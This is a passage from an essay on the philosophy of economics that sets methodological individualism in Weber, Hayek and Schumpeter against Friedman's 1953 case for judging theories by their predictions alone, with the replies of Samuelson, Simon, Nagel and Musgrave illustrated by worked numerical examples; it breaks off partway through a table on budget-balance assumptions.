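# Methodological individualism in the social sciences and Friedman's defence of unrealistic economic assumptions

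## Two claims about how to explain social outcomes

Methodological individualism is the rule that social scientists should explain social outcomes through the actions of individuals and the beliefs and aims behind those actions. A social outcome is anything that many people bring about between them, such as the price of bread, the rate of unemployment, the spread of a religion or the result of an election. Economists who spell out their philosophical assumptions usually profess this rule before any other. Many of them also hold that a theory of individual choice should be judged by its predictions, a view best known from *The Methodology of Positive Economics* by the American economist Milton Friedman (1953). The two claims answer different questions and have different histories, although they are easily mistaken for parts of a single outlook.

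### Where the rule came from

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the rule its classic statement in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. Weber accepted the common practice of talking about states, associations and business corporations as if they were persons with their own plans and losses. But as Joseph Heath explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, he asked sociologists to treat such bodies as the result of what particular people do, because only individuals act in ways that an observer can understand.

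"Understand" here means grasping a person's reasons from the inside. Heath's example is that coughing is behaviour, while apologising afterwards is action. The cough has a cause, but the apology has a reason, which anyone who has apologised can understand. Weber thought this gave social scientists a kind of knowledge that no natural scientist can have of a planet or a gas, and that it would be foolish to discard it. He applied the idea strictly, even to the state. *The research programme of methodological individualism* (Bellido 2024) quotes at length his letter of March 1920 to the economist Robert Liefmann, in which he wrote that for a sociologist the state is no more than the chance that particular kinds of action occur. On this view, a tax office is the likelihood that certain clerks will send out demands and that most people will pay them.

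Weber expected sociologists to work with a model of a person, not to discover what each taxpayer had in mind. He found it convenient to make that person rational and to treat anger, habit and confusion as departures from the pure case. So from the beginning, the actor in the theory differed somewhat from real people.

The name is older than Weber's book. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, used it as a chapter title in 1908 and brought it into English a year later. Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, shows that Schumpeter meant something much more modest than most later users of the phrase. Economists had long been quarrelling over whether their subject should be abstract theory or historical research, and Schumpeter proposed a division of labour. Pure economic theory would start from individuals and their wants, and for that purpose it was "irrelevant why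 people demand certain goods". Other researchers could study where the wants came from. Much later he gave the example of a housewife at the market, whose purchases an economist can analyse without asking what formed her habits. He called the broader doctrine that all social phenomena resolve into individual decisions needing no further analysis untenable as a theory of the social process, and it was others who made the rule a general one for all the social sciences.

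Friedrich Hayek, in *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, which began as a series of articles in the 1940s, wanted a good deal more from methodological individualism than Schumpeter had. He thought the task of social science was to explain order that nobody planned, and his simplest example is a footpath. People crossing wild country each look for the easiest way through. Whoever goes first makes that line slightly easier for the next person, who is then more likely to follow it. After enough crossings there is a clear track that none of the walkers designed, and the other routes fall out of use.

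Hayek thought this explanation convinces us because we know how we would behave if we had to find our way, and hardly at all because anyone has watched tracks form. He added that it does not let anyone predict where the track will run. He thought the same of the equations economists use to describe a whole system of prices. These show how the prices depend on one another, but nobody knows the numerical constants, so nobody can calculate the exact effect of a given change. Such knowledge can still rule out some outcomes, and Hayek called it an "explanation of the principle".

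A second example comes from Heath's account of Hayek's view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A researcher who finds a steady correlation between the date of the first frost and the price of wheat might be able to trade on it, but does not yet understand the price. To understand it, the researcher has to explain the correlation through people's choices. An early frost cuts the harvest, so farmers who still have wheat to sell compete less with one another, buyers compete harder for what there is, and the price goes up. Hayek was still making this point in his 1974 Nobel lecture, where he complained that governments had based thirty years of monetary and financial policy on a supposed correlation between total employment and total demand.

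In Hayek's version, people's choices depend on what they believe, whether or not they are right. To explain why a medicine sells, an economist has to know what the buyers think it will cure, and a chemist's private knowledge that it cures nothing does not help explain the sales.

### What a follower of the rule need not believe

Ontological individualism is the claim that society consists only of individuals and their relations. It is a claim about what exists, but people easily mistake it for one about how to explain things. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, in a passage headed as a statement of methodological individualism, wrote that "the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal". That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the best explanation of a country's execution rate will mention hangmen. Jeroen Van Bouwel, in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism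 Debate*, calls inferring how to explain something from what it is made of the "ontological fallacy". Hodgson adds that if wholes had to be explained by their smallest parts, there would be no reason to stop at people, who are themselves made of subatomic particles.

The rule also implies no political position, although both its supporters and its critics have often supposed that it does. Schumpeter wrote in 1908 that political and methodological individualism have nothing in common, and Weber called it a "tremendous misunderstanding" to read an individualistic system of values into the method. Hayek granted that the collectivist method and collectivist politics are logically distinct, but argued that people who think they can grasp society as a whole will soon want to direct it as a whole. Any psychological link between method and politics is evidently not universal, since Jon Elster defended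 methodological individualism as a Marxist in the 1980s and used it to repair Marxist explanations.

Finally, the rule is compatible with society shaping people. By contrast, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked readers to imagine men sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. Heath calls this atomism and firmly distinguishes it from Weber's position, since a person's aims can come from parents, a church or a trade and still explain what the person does. Bulle (2025), in *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, goes further and argues that the original doctrine was anti-reductionist, because the meanings it uses to explain action are socially constructed.

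### Individuals alone, or individuals and their relations

If people's aims and meanings come partly from society, it is unclear how much we explain by pointing to individuals. Hodgson finds that advocates of methodological individualism have rarely said whether they want explanations in terms of individuals alone or of individuals plus the relations between them.

He argues that nobody has ever explained a social outcome in terms of individuals alone. The most promising case looks like two people trading in a market, but even they depend on social rules. They have to communicate about prices, so they share a language, which is a system of rules. They transfer ownership, so there must be property rights and someone to enforce them. An economist can try to explain those rules as the outcome of earlier choices, perhaps with game theory, but every game already has rules before the first move.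 The regress therefore has no natural end at which isolated people exist without institutions.

If explanations may cite relations between individuals, the rule becomes workable but much less distinctive. Hayek himself described individuals as points in a network of relationships. When one policeman replaces another at a post, the new man may differ from his predecessor in almost every respect, but the structure survives because he takes over certain attitudes towards other people and becomes the object of certain attitudes of theirs. Hodgson objects that such a structure is exactly what other social theorists mean by "social structure". An explanation that needs both people and structures could as fairly be called methodological structuralism, and he would prefer to drop the individualist label.

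That is a strong case against the narrow reading, but a weaker one against calling the broader reading individualism. Even if every explanation has to mention relations, requiring it to work through what people did and why is still a substantive requirement. Explaining the wheat price by the frost doesn't meet it until the explanation includes what farmers and buyers did. This broader version, which allows relations, is the one that social scientists can follow in practice.

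### Friedman's claim and the maximising firm

Friedman held that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions about the kind of phenomena it is meant to explain agree with experience. He therefore thought it largely irrelevant whether the theory's assumptions, the statements about agents or circumstances from which its predictions follow, describe real people accurately.

A later collection of studies with the same title, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, describes the essay as the most cited and most controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics. The main assumption Friedman wanted to protect was that firms maximise their returns. Critics had objected that business people do not, and could not, behave this way.

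A joiner makes chairs. Each costs £40 in wood and labour, however many the joiner makes. At £100 the joiner can sell one chair a week, and to sell each additional chair the joiner has to cut the price of all of them by £10.

| Chairs a week | Price of each | Total revenue | Revenue added by the last chair | Cost added by the last chair | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £100 | £100 | £40 | £60 |
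| 2 | £90 | £180 | £80 | £40 | £100 |
| 3 | £80 | £240 | £60 | £40 | £120 |
| 4 | £70 | £280 | £40 | £40 | £120 |
| 5 | £60 | £300 | £20 | £40 | £100 |

Economists call the revenue added by the last chair marginal revenue, and the cost added by it marginal cost. The second chair sells for £90 but adds only £80 to revenue, because the joiner also has to cut the price of the first by £10. Another chair raises profit if its marginal revenue is above its marginal cost and lowers profit if it is below, so profit is greatest where the two are equal, which here is at the fourth chair. The fourth chair adds as much cost as revenue, so the joiner does equally well with three, but there would be a single best point if output could vary by tiny amounts. A workshop rent of £50 a week would lower every figure in the last column by £50 without changing the best output.

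The arithmetic is easy once the table is filled in, but to fill it in the joiner would have to know how many chairs would sell at prices nobody has ever charged. Friedman defended the hypothesis that firms behave *as if* they sought the greatest expected returns and knew all they needed to achieve them. This hypothesis does not require any joiner to know those sales figures or to have heard of marginal revenue.

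### Accepting one claim without the other

Methodological individualism is a claim about what an explanation must contain, while Friedman's claim is about how to test a theory, whatever it contains. A person can accept either one, both or neither, and each of the four combinations has had adherents or near-adherents.

| | Explain through individuals' actions? | Judge a theory by its predictions alone? |
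|---|---|---|
| Weber and Hayek | Yes | No |
| Textbook economics | Yes | Yes, where it follows Friedman |
| Émile Durkheim | No | No |
| Purely statistical forecasting | No | Yes |

The first row rests on the idea of understanding. Hayek accepted that events could refute a theory if they turned out in a way it had ruled out, but he valued the account of the footpath even though it does not predict any particular path. Friedman agreed that an economist, being human, has a kind of data about people that a physicist lacks about matter, but he denied that this makes any fundamental difference between the sciences.

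The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* notes that the French sociologist Durkheim is usually contrasted with Weber. Durkheim looked for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, not in the minds of individuals. He wrote more than half a century before Friedman's essay, so his "No" in the last column is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because someone searching for the determining cause of something wants more than a formula that predicts it.

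The steep fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s illustrates the last row. Heath, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines criminologists establishing by statistics alone that the cause was a fall in the number of young men. He thinks this would be a genuine discovery, even though it would not show what goes through a criminal's mind. A forecaster who used the same figures to predict next year's crime rate correctly would pass Friedman's test without saying why anyone commits a crime.

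So the two claims are logically independent, but they may not fit together as well as textbook economics needs them to. Suppose that the joiner has never thought about marginal revenue and simply charges what the joiner across the street charges, and that the price is £70, just as the maximising model predicts. By Friedman's standard the model has succeeded. By Weber's the explanation is incomplete, because nobody did the reasoning that was supposed to make the price intelligible. Weber's rational actor was also a simplification, but he compared it with what people actually did, and the difference was part of what he wanted to study. Hayek's account of the footpath is convincing because we recognise how the walkers behave. If the walkers were instead surveyors who had calculated the best route across the whole region, the account might predict the same path, but we would have no reason to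 believe that it explained how the path formed. Even if a model is entirely about individuals, when the motives it gives them are fictions, it is unclear that the choices of any real individual have explained anything.

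## Friedman's 1953 argument: falling balls, leaves and billiard players

Friedman did not think a fictional motive was a fault in a theory. He wrote his essay after a long quarrel over the hypothesis that firms maximise profits. He complained that both sides had concentrated on how managers make decisions, and that almost nobody had checked whether markets behaved as the hypothesis implied. He credited one critic, the economist Richard Lester, with some evidence on how employment had changed, and noted that only one of the other papers in the quarrel had mentioned it.

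### The argument in steps

Friedman's reasoning is spread over several pages, but it comes down to this:

1. The goal of a science is to make correct predictions about things that nobody has yet observed.
2. The test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience, and the predictions that count are those about its target phenomena, the class of phenomena it is designed to explain.
3. A theory is important if it explains much by little, which means picking a few factors out of a mass of circumstances and predicting well from those alone.
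4. Such a theory leaves out nearly everything, so its assumptions are false as descriptions.
5. It is therefore pointless to ask whether an assumption is exactly true. The useful question is whether it is close enough to the truth for the purpose in hand.
6. The only way to find out is to see whether the theory predicts accurately enough.
7. So comparing the assumptions with reality is not a second test of the theory. There is only one test, and it is prediction.

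Friedman's "predictions" could be about the past. A hypothesis may imply that something happened in 1906, and checking the records is a test if the person making the prediction does not already know what they contain. Passing never proves a hypothesis, but economists can trust it more after it has survived many chances to fail. Friedman would also reject a hypothesis if its predictions went wrong more often than those of a rival.

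The claim that assumptions are false as descriptions led Friedman to write, in his most notorious sentence, that "in general, the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". As an illustration, he imagined a completely realistic theory of the wheat market. It would be useless, because it would have to cover the coins that traders use, the colour of their eyes, the size of their families and the chemistry of the soil.

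Friedman admitted that no critic wanted a theory like that. They wanted more realistic assumptions, but would have stopped well short of eye colour. His reply to them is the essay's central argument. Ignoring a trader's costs is worse than ignoring the colour of his eyes, presumably because costs have more effect on what he does. But costs and eye colour both vary from one trader to the next, so looking at them doesn't show which matters more. An economist has to add each factor to the theory and see whether the predictions improve. Critics who rank one assumption as more realistic than another are therefore already relying on predictions, whether or not they notice.

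This argument is persuasive for theories that leave things out, but less obviously so for theories that assume something false, which is the point later critics pressed hardest.

### A ball, a feather and a longer fall

Friedman's first extended example comes from physics. A body falling in a vacuum near the earth gains about 32 feet per second of speed every second, whatever its shape. The distance it has fallen after *t* seconds is

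*s* = ½*gt*²

where *s* is in feet and *g* is 32. To get the time from the distance, the formula becomes *t* = √(2*s*/*g*). A ball dropped from a roof 64 feet up should therefore land after √(128/32) seconds, which is 2 seconds. A real ball falls through air, which presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch, but it still lands so close to the predicted time that someone with a stopwatch would see no difference.

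Friedman compared this with dropping a feather and dropping a ball from an aeroplane, but gave no times for either. The table is based on the assumptions that the feather drifts down at 4 feet per second and that air resistance keeps the ball below 300 feet per second.

| What falls | Distance | Air pressure (pounds per square inch) | Time by the formula | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ball from a roof | 64 feet | 15 | 2 seconds | Very slightly over 2 seconds |
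| A feather from the same roof | 64 feet | 15 | 2 seconds | About 16 seconds |
| A ball from 30,000 feet down to 20,000 feet | 10,000 feet | About 4, rising to about 7 | 25 seconds | At least 33 seconds |

Someone testing the formula by its assumption would presumably measure the air pressure and decide whether it was close enough to zero. But the pressure is the same for the ball dropped from the roof and the feather, and the formula works for the ball but fails badly for the feather. The ball dropped from the aeroplane is an even harder case for this test, because it falls through air much closer to a vacuum than the air at street level, yet the formula is less accurate for it than for the ball from the roof. The formula predicts that it will be moving at 800 feet per second when it passes 20,000 feet, whereas a real ball stops gaining speed long before it reaches the ground.

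Asking whether 15 is a small number doesn't help either, because the same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch. The pressure is small if the formula works at that pressure, and whether it works depends on how much error matters. Friedman suggested two standards for judging this. One is the accuracy of a rival theory that is equally good in other respects. The other, when a more accurate theory exists but takes more work to use, is whether the added accuracy justifies the work. Physicists can calculate the effect of air resistance, but to do so for a ball dropped from a roof they would have to find out more about the ball, and their prediction would improve by only a tiny fraction of a second.

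He went on to deny that the formula assumes a vacuum. It can be stated without the word, as the claim that over a wide range of circumstances a body falls ½*gt*² feet in *t* seconds. Talk of a vacuum is a short way of saying that the air, the shape of the body and the name of the person who dropped it make no appreciable difference. A ball dropped through air does not fall in a vacuum either, so Friedman would not say that the formula fails for a feather because its assumption is false. He said instead that the assumption is false for a feather *because* the formula does not work there.

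### Leaves and billiard players

In Friedman's second example, the assumption is no longer a simplification. He asked readers to suppose that the leaves on a tree are placed as if each leaf tried to get as much sunlight as it could, given the position of its neighbours, knew the laws of optics, and could move at once to any free spot. This implies that leaves will generally be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, if the tree stands on the northern slope of a hill or something else shades its south side. Friedman thought these implications plainly agreed with experience.

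Leaves don't try, know or move about, but Friedman replied that the hypothesis is only about how densely they grow, not about whether they think. The fiction that "leaves seek sunlight" also replaces an indefinitely long list of rules, such as one for a tree alone in a level field and another for a tree in a forest on a northern slope, and shows how to extend the list to a tree that nobody has yet considered.

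A better explanation is that sunlight helps leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more light. Friedman also preferred this explanation. He said its advantage was that it belonged to a more general theory, which covered many other phenomena and had passed many more tests. He denied that he preferred it because its assumptions were more realistic.

Friedman applies the argument to people with the example of an expert billiard player, which he took from a 1948 article he had written with the statistician Leonard Savage. An observer could probably predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he judges every angle exactly, instantly solves the equations for the best path and sends the ball along it. No player does this. Friedman wrote that if someone asks the player how he chooses his shots, he may answer that he simply works them out, and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck.

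Unlike the leaves, the billiard example gives a reason to expect the fiction to work before anyone has observed many shots. People who could not somehow reach much the same result as the equations would not be expert players. The reasoning is good, but it covers only people already selected for their success, and the same equations would be a poor guide to a beginner's shots.

Friedman thought it only a short step from these examples to the hypothesis that firms behave as if they were maximising their returns. The joiner who charges £70 for a chair needs to know no more about marginal revenue than the billiard player knows about geometry. Friedman argued that firms that do not behave roughly like maximisers are unlikely to stay in business for long, and that something like natural selection therefore keeps the hypothesis approximately true.

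Friedman thought it even more important that economists had used the hypothesis on countless particular problems and the facts had repeatedly failed to contradict it. But he did not list these successes. He said they were scattered through memoranda, articles and books that people had written for other purposes, and that such evidence tended to become part of the "tradition and folklore of a science". His reliance on evidence he did not list is awkward, because the whole argument depends on how well the hypothesis's predictions have done.

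### What Friedman conceded

Friedman qualified the essay's most notorious sentence in a footnote, warning that the converse is false, since unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. An economist who attributed the joiner's prices to the phases of the moon would be making an unrealistic assumption, but the resulting theory would not be significant.

He also held that a theory includes the conditions under which it works. His best example is the American cigarette industry. To predict how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he was ready to treat the manufacturers as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell an identical product and are each too small to affect its price. The same assumption would have failed badly in the Second World War. The manufacturers' costs must have risen while the law limited their prices, so perfect competitors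 would have made fewer cigarettes, but the manufacturers made many more. Friedman supposed that each company wanted to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand. He added that economists would doubtless have foreseen this, but he did not explain how they could have done so without looking at what the companies were really like.

A theory cannot come with complete instructions for its own use, so applying it takes judgement. Friedman's example is a chalk mark on a blackboard. Someone drawing a demand curve should treat the mark as a line with no width. Someone colouring in a map has to treat it as a surface, because lines with no width would never fill the map. A chalk manufacturer has to treat it as a solid, because a mark with no thickness would use up no chalk. Similarly, an economist may treat the same firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and as a monopolist for another.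 Friedman thought people learned to make such choices through experience in the right scientific surroundings and could not be taught to make them by rote.

Successful predictions do not even single out one theory. Suppose the government taxes lemonade at 10p a bottle and the price rises by exactly 10p. The makers may be competing with one another and able to produce any amount at the same cost per bottle, so buyers pay the whole tax. But the price would also rise by 10p if competing makers had costs that rose with output and demand happened to increase by the right amount at the same time. A monopolist with a constant cost per bottle would also raise its price by 10p if each extra penny on the price always lost it the same percentage of its remaining sales, because its most profitable price would then always be a fixed sum above its cost.

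More evidence can rule out some of these possibilities, but in Friedman's view it can never leave just one. He thought economists then have to choose by simplicity and fruitfulness. A theory is simpler if making a prediction with it requires less initial knowledge. It is more fruitful if its predictions are more precise and cover a wider area, and if it suggests more lines of research. He granted that neither notion is completely objective and that the choice is partly arbitrary. He therefore used criteria besides prediction to choose between theories, although he accepted only prediction as a test of their validity.

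Friedman softens his argument most by conceding that assumptions can provide indirect evidence. His example is basing-point pricing, a system in which every seller charges for delivery as if the goods had come from one agreed place. He argued that if business people seek the highest returns by any means, including monopoly, they will tend to adopt this system when producers are few, transport is expensive, demand keeps shifting from place to place and open price agreements are illegal. An economist who wants to predict market behaviour will call the statement about motives the assumption and the statement about pricing the implication.

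A government lawyer has a different purpose, which is to decide whom to prosecute for conspiracy under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopoly. The lawyer starts from the pricing system, supposes that the sellers designed it to help them collude, and infers that those who take part are conspiring. Here the hypothesis implies something about the sellers' intentions, which their letters and memoranda can confirm or refute. Friedman warned that a hypothesis that succeeds for the lawyer need not succeed for the economist, though its success should give the economist somewhat more confidence in it, depending on how closely related the two kinds of phenomena are.

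Friedman used the same idea to explain why people with different training trust different theories. His example was the hypothesis that, in a competitive industry, employers' prejudices have no effect on whether they discriminate by race or religion. Economists tend to believe it because the assumption that employers care only about money has worked well for them elsewhere. Sociologists have had less success with that assumption and are more suspicious. Friedman thought both groups had some evidence for their attitudes, but none that was conclusive, and that the decisive test was still whether the hypothesis worked for hiring.

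By this reasoning, economists should give some weight to what managers know and want when judging the theory of the maximising firm. Yet Friedman called surveys of business people almost entirely useless for testing hypotheses, though they might suggest new ones.

### Was Friedman an instrumentalist?

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true. Most readers have taken Friedman for an instrumentalist, some with approval. A realist thinks a good theory is at least partly right about what is really going on, including things nobody can observe directly. If Friedman was an instrumentalist, the maximisation hypothesis does not explain why the joiner charges £70, and he never meant it to. If he was a realist, the hypothesis implies that the pursuit of profit is the main force behind the price, and it could be wrong about that even if every price it predicted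 were correct.

The economist Lawrence Boland made the best-known case for the first reading in 1979. He argued that the essay is an instrumentalist argument for instrumentalism "and nothing more", and that Friedman's critics had all misunderstood it. Much of the text supports him. Friedman described the ultimate goal of a science as a theory that yields valid predictions, and he said that physicists accept the formula for falling bodies because it works, "not because we live in an approximate vacuum". The example of the leaves also supports Boland, since nobody could believe the hypothesis about them.

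Other passages are harder to reconcile with this reading. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki cites Friedman's remark that "appearances are deceptive" and that science reveals a "more fundamental and relatively simple structure" behind them. Someone who wanted a theory only for making predictions would not need a structure behind appearances. Friedman also wrote in his conclusion that a theory typically asserts that certain forces are important and others are not. Mäki interprets this as the language of a realist, who leaves out minor causes to isolate the major ones.

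Mäki separates two uses of "as if" that Friedman ran together. A ball falls as if gravity were the only force acting on it, and gravity is real even though it does not act alone. Leaves grow as if they wanted sunlight, but here the force itself, the desire for sunlight, is fictional. For the same reason, Mäki denies that assuming profit maximisation is like assuming a vacuum. Assuming that firms seek the greatest returns introduces a force, as assuming gravity does, whereas assuming a vacuum removes one.

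Mäki openly says that he is partly rewriting the essay, and he sets the leaves example aside because it does not fit his reading. Edward Mariyani-Squire, in *Critical reflections on a realist interpretation of Friedman's 'Methodology of Positive Economics'*, objects to this and argues that the text supports an instrumentalist account of unrealistic assumptions without being strained. Omitting the leaves is certainly a serious loss, because Friedman used them, with the billiard player, to extend his argument from physics to the firm.

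Much of the best evidence for a realist Friedman comes from outside the essay. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, cites a 1963 article by Friedman and the economic historian Anna Schwartz. The two had found that changes in the amount of money tended to come before booms and slumps. They said they would not adopt a "pin theory" of the business cycle even if they discovered that the production of dressmakers' pins had followed an equally regular pattern for ninety years. Pins are a tiny part of the economy, and nobody can think of how making more or fewer of them would cause a slump. Hoover concludes that Friedman cared whether the causes in a theory were real, and he traces this attitude to the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who called economic theory "an engine for the discovery of concrete truth".

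The pins are good evidence of how Friedman worked but weaker evidence of what he meant in 1953. A reader could accept the essay and still reject the pin theory, by appealing to the indirect evidence of other hypotheses about what small industries can do. Hoover also takes the passage about leaves to show that Friedman preferred explanations that give the real mechanism. Friedman did prefer the explanation in which sunlight makes leaves grow, but he said explicitly that its realism was not the reason.

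A different approach is to deny that Friedman was taking sides. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, counts 73 uses of "assumption" or "assumptions" in the essay, about half of them in quotation marks that Friedman never explained. Hoyningen-Huene thinks Friedman had in mind something like Weber's ideal types, which are deliberately one-sided models such as the rational actor. In the fifth part of the essay, Friedman did call the perfectly competitive firm and the monopolist "ideal types", and he said that such types isolate the features crucial for a particular problem.

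Friedman could plausibly have been influenced by Weber through the economist Frank Knight, whose seminar he attended in Chicago in 1935 or 1936. Knight took the students line by line through the first three chapters of Weber's *Economy and Society*. But Friedman did not cite Weber in the essay, so the case for influence is circumstantial. Nor does a link to Weber settle whether to call Friedman an instrumentalist, since Galbács (2019), in *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53. A Weberian reading*, also connects him with Weber and still calls him one.

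Hoyningen-Huene's stronger point is that scientists use false models without becoming instrumentalists. Physicists have treated the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, while knowing that it consists of particles, because the model predicted well enough and they had nothing better. He also offers a way to tell Friedman's examples apart. A physicist can gradually improve the account of the falling ball by adding air resistance and then the slight change in gravity with height, but no series of small corrections will make the account of a leaf that wants sunlight realistic. Hoyningen-Huene groups the calculating manager with the leaves, whereas Mäki compares the profit motive with gravity.

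Both sides can be right, because the maximisation hypothesis makes one claim about firms' motives and another about their knowledge. Most firms do want profit, so the claim about motive exaggerates something real. But the full knowledge of costs and demand that Friedman attributed to firms stands in for whatever they actually do to set prices. His general statements about science fit the claim about motive, while his examples of the leaves and the billiard player fit the claim about knowledge, which may be why both sides can quote him in support.

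Friedman made a policy of not replying to commentaries on the essay, but Boland reports that he called the 1979 article "entirely correct". According to Basharzad, the economist Deirdre McCloskey recalled a letter in which Friedman told her he regretted the essay, but he found its claims basically right when he reread it in 2002 or 2003.

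## Which false assumptions do no harm: the replies to Friedman

In 1962 the American Economic Association held a symposium on Friedman's method, where the philosopher Ernest Nagel and the economists Paul Samuelson and Herbert Simon all criticised it. They agreed that every theory simplifies, but denied that this excuses every false assumption. Nurmi, in *F-Twist, Rationality and Political Institutions*, finds much the same complaint in Nagel and later critics, who thought Friedman had made one sweeping claim about several different types of assumption.

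### Incomplete, false or idealised

Nagel thought Friedman used "unrealistic" in three senses. An assumption may be incomplete, like a description of a wheat trader that omits the colour of his eyes. It may be false, like the claim that the trader knows the size of next year's harvest. Or it may describe an ideal case, such as a vacuum, which real cases approach more or less closely.

Incompleteness is harmless, because every statement leaves something out. Idealisation is often harmless too, if scientists can work out how real cases differ from the ideal one, as physicists can for air resistance. Plain falsehood is more serious, because a theory that needs a false assumption will have false consequences somewhere. On this view, Friedman's mistake was to use the harmless cases to excuse the harmful one. The example of eye colour shows only that theories have to be incomplete, which doesn't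 justify assuming that business people have knowledge they lack.

Long (2006), in *Realism and Abstraction in Economics*, uses a distinction that goes back to Aristotle to explain how an incomplete description differs from a false one. Thinking about a horse without thinking about its colour is different from thinking about a colourless horse. Similarly, an economist who doesn't mention traders' mistakes has said nothing false about them, but a model of perfect competition in which every trader has complete information rules those mistakes out. A critic can therefore ask for realism without asking for ever more detail, since the demand is only that economists not deny what they leave out. Mäki borrows the wording of the courtroom oath to make this point, saying that a theory can contain nothing but the truth even though no theory can contain the whole truth.

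Friedman could reply that an economist who leaves a factor unspecified often can't predict anything. To calculate when a ball will land, a physicist has to put in some figure for air resistance, even if it is zero. Long answers by reading the law of gravity as a comparison. If gravity alone would pull a body down five feet in a certain time, then the body will end up five feet lower than it would have without gravity, whatever other forces act on it.

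This explains well what difference gravity makes, but not when a feather will land. Long also admits an exception for cases where gravity brings the body up against another force that it would otherwise have missed. The feather is one such case, because the air slows it only once gravity has made it fall. Economic causes can interfere with one another in the same way. A larger tomato harvest normally makes tomatoes cheaper than they would otherwise have been, but it may not if the glut itself makes more people want tomatoes.

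### Samuelson and the F-twist

Samuelson gave the name "F-twist" to the idea that a theory's false assumptions do not count against it as long as its predictions are good. Friedman's essay supports a weaker version, in which falsehood is irrelevant, and a stronger one, in which it is a merit. Mäki rejects the stronger version, pointing out that if falsehood were a merit, physicists could improve the law of falling bodies by assuming infinite air pressure, and economists could improve their theory of the firm by assuming that managers try to make the largest possible losses.

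Samuelson's main argument, which is purely logical, also works against the weaker version. Every assumption follows from itself, so a theory's assumptions are among its consequences. The theory and its full set of consequences are therefore equivalent, since each implies the other. If an assumption is false, at least one consequence is false, and nobody can say that the theory has failed only an irrelevant test.

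In the joiner example from the first section, the theory is that the joiner calculates marginal revenue and acts on it. This predicts that a chair will cost £70 and that the joiner, if asked, could say how much the fourth chair adds to revenue. If the chair does cost £70 but the joiner can't answer, one prediction is correct and the other is wrong. Samuelson's advice was to keep the part of a theory that the facts support and drop the rest.

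The logic is sound, but Friedman never claimed that all of a theory's consequences were true, only those about the phenomena it was designed to explain. The joiner's answers to questions are not among those phenomena. The economist Fritz Machlup replied differently in 1964, arguing that a theory cut down to its confirmed consequences would merely restate the evidence. Suppose that the price of wood rises and each chair now costs £60 to make. The maximising model implies that the joiner will raise his price to £80, where the last chair again adds as much to revenue as to cost. Someone who has kept only the confirmed statement that the joiner charges £70 cannot predict the new price. Economists therefore need the false part of the theory for cases they have not yet observed, and they need some reason to trust it there.

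### How near is near enough?

Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, reprints Simon's short contribution, which attacked something that most of Friedman's critics had conceded. Simon divided the theory of the firm into three propositions:

- X: business people want to maximise profits.
- Y: they can and do make the calculations that tell them how.
- Z: prices and quantities are at the levels that maximise profits.

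Simon understood Friedman to be saying that X and Y can be false as long as Z is true. Most critics had accepted that Z was the proposition economists could test. Simon called this nonsense, because nobody had ever observed whether real firms were at their most profitable positions. To check that £70 is the joiner's best price, an economist would have to know how many chairs would sell at every other price, which the joiner doesn't know. Any confidence in Z must therefore come from X and Y, and Simon thought the evidence against Y was overwhelming. He wanted economists to find out what business people actually do and rebuild the theory of markets on that.

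An economist on Friedman's side could reply that the usual tests concern changes, and that we can check whether chairs become more expensive when wood does without knowing the best price. This is a fair reply, but such tests are easy to pass. A joiner who always adds 75 per cent to the cost of making a chair would also charge £70 at first and more when wood became more expensive. In the same volume, Wade Hands observes that economic theories often predict only whether something will go up or down, so we may learn very little from evidence that agrees with a theory.

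Simon also proposed replacing Friedman's rule with the principle of continuity of approximation: if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately correct. On this view, Galileo studied vacuums because real conditions sometimes come close to them. Simon called false assumptions a "necessary evil", which scientists accept because they can only calculate so much. He added that ordinary tests of statistical significance do not help to decide what is close enough, because they assess whether a gap between theory and observation is likely to be due to chance, not whether it is too large to tolerate.

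The principle is a sensible working rule, but it fails in some economic models. The economist Peter Diamond published a famous one in 1971. Suppose that many shops sell the same kettle, which costs them £20, and that every customer would pay up to £50 for it. Customers don't know what a particular shop charges until they go in. If looking in another shop cost nothing, competition would push the price down to £20. Now suppose that it costs 10p in time and effort. When every shop is charging £20, any one of them can charge £20.05, because a customer who is already inside will not spend 10p to save 5p. Every shop can do the same, and once they all charge £20.05, each can go a little higher. The process stops only at £50. Assuming that shopping around is free, when it actually costs 10p, therefore makes the predicted price £30 too low.

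Few real markets look like this, since some people enjoy shopping around and others can compare prices without leaving home. But the example shows that an economist can't tell whether an assumption is close enough to the truth just from how close it is. The economist also has to change the assumption slightly and work out the result again.

### A balanced budget, three ways

The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought the dispute had gone wrong because economists use the same form of words to make different kinds of assumption. *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (Musgrave 1981) distinguishes negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions, and argues that Friedman's most notorious sentence is false of all three.

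Suppose that a country neither trades nor borrows abroad. Its private savings then have to pay for both business investment and the government's deficit, so

investment = private savings − government deficit.

An economist says "assume that the government balances its budget" and predicts that private savings of £100 billion will lead to investment of £100 billion. This assumption could mean any of the following.

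| Type of assumption | What the economist is claiming | If the deficit is £1 billion | If the deficit is £30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Any deficit is too small to make a noticeable difference | True for most purposes: investment is £99 billion | False: investment is £70 billion |
| Domain | The prediction holds only if the budget balances | No prediction | No prediction |
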